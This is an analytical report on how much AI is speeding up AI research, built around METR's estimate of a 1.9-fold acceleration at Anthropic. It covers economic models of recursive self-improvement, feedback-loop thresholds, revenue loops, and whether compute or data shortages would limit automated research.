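METR compared AI progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period. For well-defined tasks in general, METR estimated that it was roughly 2 times as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

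Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier progress was slower than the industry's. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration. For example, if a score now rises by 20 points a year, the speed-up is twofold against an earlier rate of 10 points a year but only 1.4-fold against a rate of 14.

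OpenAI's version of the index has recently risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch's, which suggests a smaller change. The two indexes aren't identical, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to apply Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

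The 80% figure is harder to check than the acceleration, because a larger staff, more compute for experiments or a few good ideas could also speed up research. METR couldn't observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same people and chips but without Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

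Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the research, "but it’s hard to say exactly how much".

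There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement despite this. It doesn't take payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its researchers also hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, Zvi writes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In February Amodei had guessed a speed-up of 15 to 20%.

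### Why a fourfold gain need not double the pace

In the March poll, staff said they produced four times as much, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's own estimates of progress. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to Zvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

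The poll question is about how much work a person produces, while the card measures how quickly test scores rise from one model to the next. Even if both are accurate, the rate of score improvement should change less than a person's output.

Overestimation probably explains part of the gap. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same proportion as the developers in METR's trial, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.8-fold, which would still be large.

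Research also needs chips, so a person who can design and code four times as many experiments may still have to wait to run them. Suppose that, for this reason, producing four times as much work only doubles the rate at which training methods improve.

Better methods are only one source of progress. In the earlier numerical example, a model's score rises by 4.8 points a year from growth in training compute and by 3 points from better methods. AI assistance speeds up the gain from better methods, while the gain from compute depends on how many chips the company can buy.

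| Rate of improvement in methods | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain from compute | Total | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 1 |
| 2 times as fast | 6.0 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times as fast | 12.0 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 2.2 times |

A fourfold gain in researchers' output could therefore multiply the overall pace by only 1.4, or more than double it if all of the gain went into better methods. The inputs are invented, so the example can't show which case is closer to the truth at Anthropic, but both are internally consistent.

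Timing lowers the measured speed-up further. Someone who works faster in March may improve a model that finishes training in July. An average since October 2025 also includes months when researchers had weaker models to help them. If the pace stayed the same for five months and was then twice as fast for six, the eleven-month average would be about 1.5 times the old pace. That would fit both the Opus 5.5 card's estimate and its conclusion that a doubling hadn't yet been sustained.

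By the same reasoning, the index's trend in test scores can't be used to tell whether the staff's poll answers are roughly right or several times too high. If the rate of improvement in methods grows with the square root of researchers' output, the rule that turned a fourfold gain into a doubling, a twelvefold gain would make methods improve about 3.5 times as fast and multiply the overall pace by about 1.9 or 2. The match with METR's figure is a coincidence. Going from a fourfold gain to a twelvefold one would raise the overall speedup only from 1.4 to about 2, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers both.

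Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration under way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

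Anthropic disagreed and still treated the threshold as not met in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published days after METR's report. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision, citing METR's estimate of 1.9 times.

If the test is a sustained doubling, the measurements can't settle the dispute. The confidence interval around 1.9 includes 2, so the true pace could easily be above or below 2. More months of data would help, particularly if they showed whether the newer pace continues. McCandlish said in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against the policy. That analysis would add much to METR's estimate only if it explained how Anthropic separates the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same year, which outsiders still can't check.

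## When would the feedback loop accelerate on its own?

AI that helps build its successors can keep speeding up progress without more people or chips only if each improvement helps research enough to make up for the next one being harder to find. The most explicit public estimate, from September 2026, puts the feedback loop at a little over half the strength needed. Several of the estimate's inputs are close to guesses, and using one published rate of algorithmic progress would put the loop over the threshold. Even below the threshold, the loop can roughly double the pace of progress, as long as staff and computing power keep growing.

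### What Good's argument leaves out

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to help the search for the next one by more than enough to offset diminishing returns. Good wrote in 1965, in a passage Salvaggio quotes, that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion once a machine could design better machines, but that ability alone isn't enough. Suppose a machine improves its own design by 10%, the better machine manages a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement never exceeds about 21%, even though every machine designs a better one.

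In a blog series from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, a researcher who had studied how results improve with more computing resources made this objection to Good, finding it very plausible that designing machines would show the same diminishing returns as chess. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that tools often help improve one another, and that a group of them sometimes improves very quickly this way. Such bursts usually end soon, and he counted no more than three in all of history that substantially changed how fast the world economy grows. That is a reason to expect most loops to fade, but none of the earlier tools could do research.

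### A model of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned Good's missing premise into something measurable. They start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

new improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is L^λ / A^β, where L is the amount of research labour, λ sets how much extra researchers help, and β sets how quickly research gets harder. If β is above zero and research labour stays the same, growth slows as A rises.

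An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency is 1 − β. With outside inputs such as staff and chips held constant, efficiency's growth rate rises if this elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when those inputs stop growing. Starting from 1, efficiency would then rise as follows.

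| Years later | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |

If the elasticity is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but its growth rate falls every year. At 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which is self-sustaining acceleration. With a constant elasticity of 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years. That is impossible, so the elasticity would have to fall at some point. In the first year, though, the three columns are hard to tell apart.

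In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below 1 when AI isn't helping with the research. One of these studies is *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

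AI's help adds a second route. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. The strength of this route is the product of its two elasticities, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

direct effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on research) > 1.

If the direct effect is 0.5 and the route through capability adds 0.4, the total is 0.9 and progress slows unless outside inputs keep growing. If that route adds 0.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this acceleration. AI could do all the research and progress could still slow because problems get harder faster than AI improves, or AI could help people enough to push the total above 1 while they remain in charge.

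### The 15% threshold

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute (computation spent on research runs) into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes

return to research × gain in effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. This estimate assumes that efficiency tripled each year. It assumes the same of effort, because staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, which means that after efficiency triples, tripling it again in the same time takes three times as much effort.

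The 6.5 comes from Epoch's data. It is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when its effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.72). Tripling efficiency therefore adds 6.5 × ln 3, or 7.1 points.

The feedback loop sustains itself if 7.1 extra points of capability triple research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

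Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. The calculation assumes that AI gave researchers no net help at that time. If it now multiplies their output by four, as Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. The strength of the loop is then

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

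Tripling efficiency would raise effort only 1.9-fold, not the threefold needed. Over the same 16 points, researchers' output would have had to rise about twelvefold instead of fourfold.

### Where the estimate is weakest

The gain in effort per point is the least certain input, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. That figure is also for work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, and the two models may have different scores.

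Research effort depends on experiments as well as people's output. If labour and experiments matter equally, four times as much labour only doubles effort, and the gain per point falls to 4%. In METR's survey, technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which implies a gain of 2 to 4% per point even if effort rises by the same factor.

On the other hand, the 9% is an average since early 2025, and whether the loop passes the threshold depends on the gain from the latest point. That gain is probably higher, since GPT-1 and GPT-2 gave researchers almost no help. Anthropic's staff also reported twice the gain with the company's best internal model in October 2026 that they reported with Mythos 5. If both answers were accurate and applied to research as a whole, the loop would have passed the threshold as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above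 Mythos 5. But the answers came from informal polls, and the scores aren't public.

The return to research depends on how fast algorithms have improved, which nobody observes directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of a rise in capability comes from more training compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Suppose the capability index rises by 14 points in a year. If training compute grew fivefold, it accounts for 10.5 of those points, and the other 3.5 imply that algorithmic efficiency rose 1.7-fold. If compute instead grew threefold, efficiency rose 2.9-fold. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

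Published estimates vary even more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given pretraining result falls to a third every year, the figure used in the calculation above. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) put the yearly improvement in pretraining at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. For pretraining and post-training together, Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.5-fold, and Ho estimated tenfold in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The table shows how much each point would have to add to research effort, with the other inputs unchanged.

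| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Gundlach, largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 13% |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a fourfold gain is enough for the loop to accelerate on its own, because 9% is above 7%. The loop's strength would be 1.18, compared with only 0.59 for a twofold gain.

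But the tenfold estimate doesn't fit well with the figure of 6.5. If efficiency rose tenfold in a year, that alone should add 15 points to the index, which is more than its recent yearly gain, even if training compute hadn't grown. If efficiency grew tenfold and compute fivefold, and the index still rose by only 14 points, then the 6.5 would have to be about 3.6, and the loop's strength would fall to 0.65. Ho's estimate may cover improvements that the index misses, but then we can't substitute it for the original figure and leave everything else unchanged.

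Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows fivefold a year and efficiency still triples, the return to research is 0.68, and each point has to add 23%.

### Doubling the pace without a runaway

The loop can make progress much faster without being strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose its strength is 0.56. Any progress that comes from more staff and chips then produces another 0.56 as much through better AI assistance. That extra progress produces 0.56 × 0.56, or 0.31, and so on. The series adds up to

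1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + 0.18 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3.

Progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. But it would slow down if staff and compute stopped growing. When the loop's strength is 1, the series has no finite sum, which also shows why 1 is the threshold.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with this. If AI alone accounts for progress being about 1.7 times as fast, and the pace has settled, the loop's strength would be about 0.41, and it would have to be 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. Both conditions are uncertain. The pace could still be rising, in which case the loop is stronger than 0.41, or the speedup could be a temporary boost from the first good coding agents. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that some critics instead point to Anthropic's spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident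 that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. Training compute hasn't accelerated, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast, and she allows for 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour needed grows with the square of that speedup, to 4 to 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help over time. She roughly estimates that researchers are now about ten times as productive. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

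She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because both numbers are very rough. A tenfold gain in labour also doesn't put the loop over the threshold. On her assumption about experiments, it means 3.2 times as much effort. Spread over at least 16 points, that is at most about 7% per point, which gives the loop a strength of at most 0.47. Cotra's warning about what comes next depends on whether the acceleration compounds, and METR measured only its speed.

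*Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), a guest post from September, is more sceptical. It uses the model by Cunningham and his co-authors to argue that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which the model produces if AI has raised research effort about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points. These values are reasonable if one distrusts the staff surveys and assumes that experiments account for a large share of the work.

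But a loop that weak would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is well above this, and only the bottom of its range comes close. Naam's figure now looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, though it could still be right for companies with weaker internal models. He said he could be wrong and that better data were needed.

Naam also cites OpenAI's records of research tasks, which show that the company's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent and nobody corrected them, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time. He also points to a chart from Anthropic in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them fully autonomously.

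This is good evidence that models can't yet develop their successors alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because people can correct the models' failures and still get much more done. Naam partly allows for this by distinguishing between AI that makes researchers more productive, AI that improves itself autonomously, and runaway self-improvement. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

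Eth and Davidson address that later stage, in which AI does all the research. If efficiency then doubles, the same chips can do about twice as much research, so effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The last two terms in the condition therefore multiply to 1, and the loop accelerates on its own only if the return to research is above 1. The central estimate of that return is exactly 1, so a small error in it could change the answer. Full automation would bring the loop much closer to the threshold than it is today, but would not guarantee that it crosses.

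### Why an acceleration could be brief

The elasticities also change as AI improves. Amdahl's law limits gains in efficiency just as it limits savings in working time. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each take half of the training compute, overall efficiency can't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the part it is good at, then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other part too.

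Some methods also have a fixed limit. If software uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, engineers can at most double the software's speed. Other algorithmic improvements have already produced manyfold gains and may have much further to go. Improvements with a fixed limit are often easier to check, so agents are likely to be best at the ones that run out soonest.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe a similar problem in their apple-picking model of AI research. Agents quickly make the easy advances and then slow down, while people start slowly but can make harder ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum summary of their work, explains that a company should therefore spend on agents first and on people afterwards. Agents may work entirely on their own and still not replace people. This challenges models like Eth and Davidson's, which rely on AI taking over the research completely.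 The challenge goes away if each new generation of agents can make the advances that the last one couldn't, but the apple-picking model alone isn't enough to predict whether that will happen.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separately derived a threshold of the same kind. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = (share of gains that reach the next model × gain in research productivity) / rate at which research gets harder.

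A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effect fades over successive cycles if R is below 1. The first term accounts for losses, such as good ideas that wait for human review or never make it into the next model. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) likewise argues that self-improvement is real but won't produce a fast takeoff, though he expected at least a year of rapid progress.

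In Burtsev's simplest model, extra staff and compute speed up progress without changing R. A company can therefore advance quickly while R is below 1, or R can pass 1 before anyone notices. The length of a development cycle limits how fast progress can accelerate. Even with unlimited research capacity, an improvement can multiply by no more than R in each cycle. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is 1.44-fold a year.

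Shorter cycles would raise this limit a lot. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If a full cycle took six weeks, the same R of 1.2 would allow about 4.9-fold growth a year. The real delay is probably longer than the gap between models, because an idea researchers have today may not be ready for the next training run.

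R can also fall back below 1. In one of Burtsev's examples, research gets harder as models approach the limit of what current methods can achieve. The rate of hardening is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at 80% of the way. If gains to research productivity stayed at 5, R would fall from 2.5 at the start to 1.25 at the halfway point. The acceleration would end at 60% of the way, when R fell below 1. A new kind of architecture could move the limit and start another acceleration.

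A feedback loop could run through the whole industry even if no single laboratory could sustain one. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published research, departing staff or access to its models. Together they have an R of 1.1, and progress accelerates for both. This gives some support to Amodei's point that rivals use Anthropic's models too. It also means an estimate of R for Anthropic alone could be too low for the industry.

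### Narrow acceleration

Everything so far treats capability as a single number. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so those skills could accelerate while others don't. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills narrow capability, and use broad capability for what determines how useful AI is in the wider economy. Broad capability will accelerate too only if each gain in efficiency adds about as much to it as the last one did. If broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, each gain in efficiency will add less.

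The narrow group could still include much of mathematics and software. Naam says AI is already superhuman at chess and Go, and he expects the same in other fields where machines can produce unlimited training data and check their own answers. He cites OpenAI's claim that AI had proved a famous result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He doesn't expect such skill to improve AI's judgement everywhere else.

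Progress could accelerate on today's tests more easily than the arrival claim could come true, because those tests mostly cover work that is easy to check. But progress on easily checked work could also help with work that is hard to check. For example, an AI that is very good at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Nobody has evidence that this is about to happen, and a calculation based on past elasticities wouldn't predict it.

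### Revenue as a second loop

More capable AI also earns money, which can pay for training compute, experiments, inference and data, all of which raise capability again. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, provides the general method for adding up such loops, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The combined condition adds the strength of these loops to that of the research loop, so the total can exceed 1 even if no single loop does.

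For a single AI company, the effect could be large. Each year, revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold and Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points. If better models caused all of that growth, each point would bring in about 8% more revenue. Spending it on training compute would give this loop a strength of about 0.08 × 6.5, or 0.51. Adding the research loop's 0.56 brings the total to 1.07, not counting the experiments the money could also pay for.

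That is an upper estimate. Some revenue growth comes from customers discovering existing models, and investors still fund much of the companies' spending. The calculation also assumes that a company can buy more chips without raising their price, which stops being true when all its rivals are buying more too.

The loop is still negligible for the economy as a whole. More than 5,000 executives surveyed by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in a study published in 2026, expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. If the index gains 42 points in that time, each point adds about 0.02% to output, and the loop has a strength of roughly 0.001.

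## Would compute or data hold back automated research?

A million automated researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run, so a shortage of chips could stop the feedback loop however clever they were. The first attempt to estimate how well research labour can replace compute at AI companies found that it does so easily under one assumption and hardly at all under another. Much past algorithmic progress also helped only because compute was growing, and some of it was really progress in data.

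AI companies use a lot of compute for experiments as well as for training the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute, and experiments took the other 90%. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Research budgets also have to pay for staff, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up between 59 and 75% of the total. They add that some discoveries can only come after others, however many researchers are at work.

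### How far labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. The standard formula, which assumes that σ is constant, is

effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is 0, effort equals whichever input is smaller.

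Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and compute stays at 1. If labour rises tenfold and σ is 0.5, effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

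With an elasticity below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. At 0.83, the limit hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in labour, but a millionfold increase produces less research effort than a thousandfold increase would at an elasticity of 1.

Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. The middle of Ho and Whitfill's range for compute's share of spending is two thirds. With that weight on compute and an elasticity of 1, ten times the labour gives only 2.2 times the effort. They calculate that this weight cuts the effective return to research to a third when AI adds labour but not compute, which puts all their estimates of the return below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

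Automated researchers compete with their own experiments for compute. Suppose that agents do all of a company's research using 1% of its compute, and the company raises their share to 50%. It then has 50 times the labour and about half the experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weights, research effort rises fivefold with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and doesn't rise with an elasticity of 0.5.

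### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became far cheaper relative to wages in those years. If compute and labour are easy to swap, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute for each employee. The researchers fitted

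ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58. At that elasticity, a company uses six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages. Labour and compute are then strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop AI models from being used to build their successors.

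They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. Perhaps results from tiny models are of little use to a company building an enormous one, so experiments have to grow with the largest models. In that case, the relevant measure is research compute divided by the compute in a full training run. Training runs grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. For example, if the price of compute halves while the largest run needs ten times as much, an experiment that uses 1% of the largest run's compute costs five times as much as before.

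Companies kept devoting a growing share of their spending to compute anyway, which suggests that extra staff couldn't substitute for experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without running more experiments produces no additional progress.

Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both results, with good reason. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant throughout the decade, and they say it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training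 compute on both sides of the second equation, so the close fit to the data is not good evidence that the equation is right.

Epoch's 90% figure implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, which is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The two sources may define research and training compute differently. An error of the same size in every year wouldn't change the first elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the decade could affect both elasticities.

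The first estimate, 2.58, also depends on the data and method used. It falls to about 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. The researchers describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means research effort would have a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300 times the starting level, too high to matter for a long time. In the experiments version, the elasticity was close to zero or below it in every check.

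### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Tom Davidson replies to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Elasticities from the wider economy imply that unlimited research labour could speed up AI progress by a factor of between 2 and 100. The elasticity for American manufacturing, about 0.7, implies a ceiling of about 6. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because a vast number of excellent researchers would have options that surplus workers in a washing-machine factory mostly lack. The researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop the failing ones early, run smaller ones and make all the software more efficient.

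He also notes that economists usually estimate these elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Those estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times.

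An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability also lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at that level. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same, because the laboratory can now train a better model with all its compute. Davidson answers that frontier-scale experiments can't be essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero for frontier experiments, as long as the improvement was real and not a by-product of growing compute.

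Davidson's best guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, so compute would probably not hold back an acceleration until its later stages. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative, and if the chance is near 10%, the compute objection could well be right.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now teach researchers more than further modelling. One option is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. Another is to test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a handful of companies can afford to do this at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money.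 Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey probably wouldn't settle the question. With equal weights, doubling the labour multiplies effort by 1.46 if the elasticity is 2 and by 1.33 if it is 0.5, a difference no manager could reliably detect. Increasing the labour a hundredfold multiplies effort by about 30 in the first case and 2 in the second. Companies can't hire that many people for a test, but they could run a hundred times as many agents.

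But such a test would partly measure the agents' own limits. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, then mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents could plateau like this because they lack good ideas, even when they have plenty of compute.

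### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Davidson's point about the past decade assumes that better algorithms would have helped just as much without more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this for pretraining. Algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. The team trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of the period, and found that the improvements together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total reduction to a factor of about 76.

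They attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 1/29 to reach a harder one. The other change was the move to the Chinchilla law's balance between model size and the amount of training text.

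By extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, the team estimates a 352-fold gain from the Transformer and a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla balance, compared with 2.6-fold from everything else it counted. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, a tiny amount today, the gain from algorithms over the period may have been just 20-fold. The team estimates that ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, gives a 32-fold gain.

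This affects the estimate of the loop's strength, which was 0.56 assuming that efficiency triples every year. If efficiency rises only 1.5-fold a year at a fixed scale, the rate Gundlach's team found for small models, the strength falls to about 0.21. The loop would therefore look much stronger while the supply of chips was growing than it would be once that growth stopped.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a modest error in the LSTM's measured trend could change the extrapolation a lot. The study also stops before reasoning models. Still, Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress so far has favoured large scales, and use an extreme model to show what could follow. Normally, capability depends on the product of algorithmic quality, A, and training compute, T. Their alternative is

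capability = min(A, T) × T,

so better algorithms help only until A catches up with T. Suppose compute stops growing at 100 while algorithms double in quality every year.

| Year | Algorithms | Capability, usual model | Capability, extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 80 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 160 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
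| 5 | 320 | 32,000 | 10,000 |

The two models are indistinguishable for three years. In the extreme one, capability then stalls at 10,000 however good the algorithms get. If compute doubled to 200 after year 5, the unused algorithmic improvements would help capability quadruple to 40,000.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would look for methods that make better use of the compute they had, as university laboratories already do. That could happen, but university researchers have worked with small budgets for years, and the small-scale gains from 2012 to 2023 were still modest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the question of what drove past gains from the harder question of what would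 happen if total compute stayed constant. The historical data are more direct evidence on the first question.

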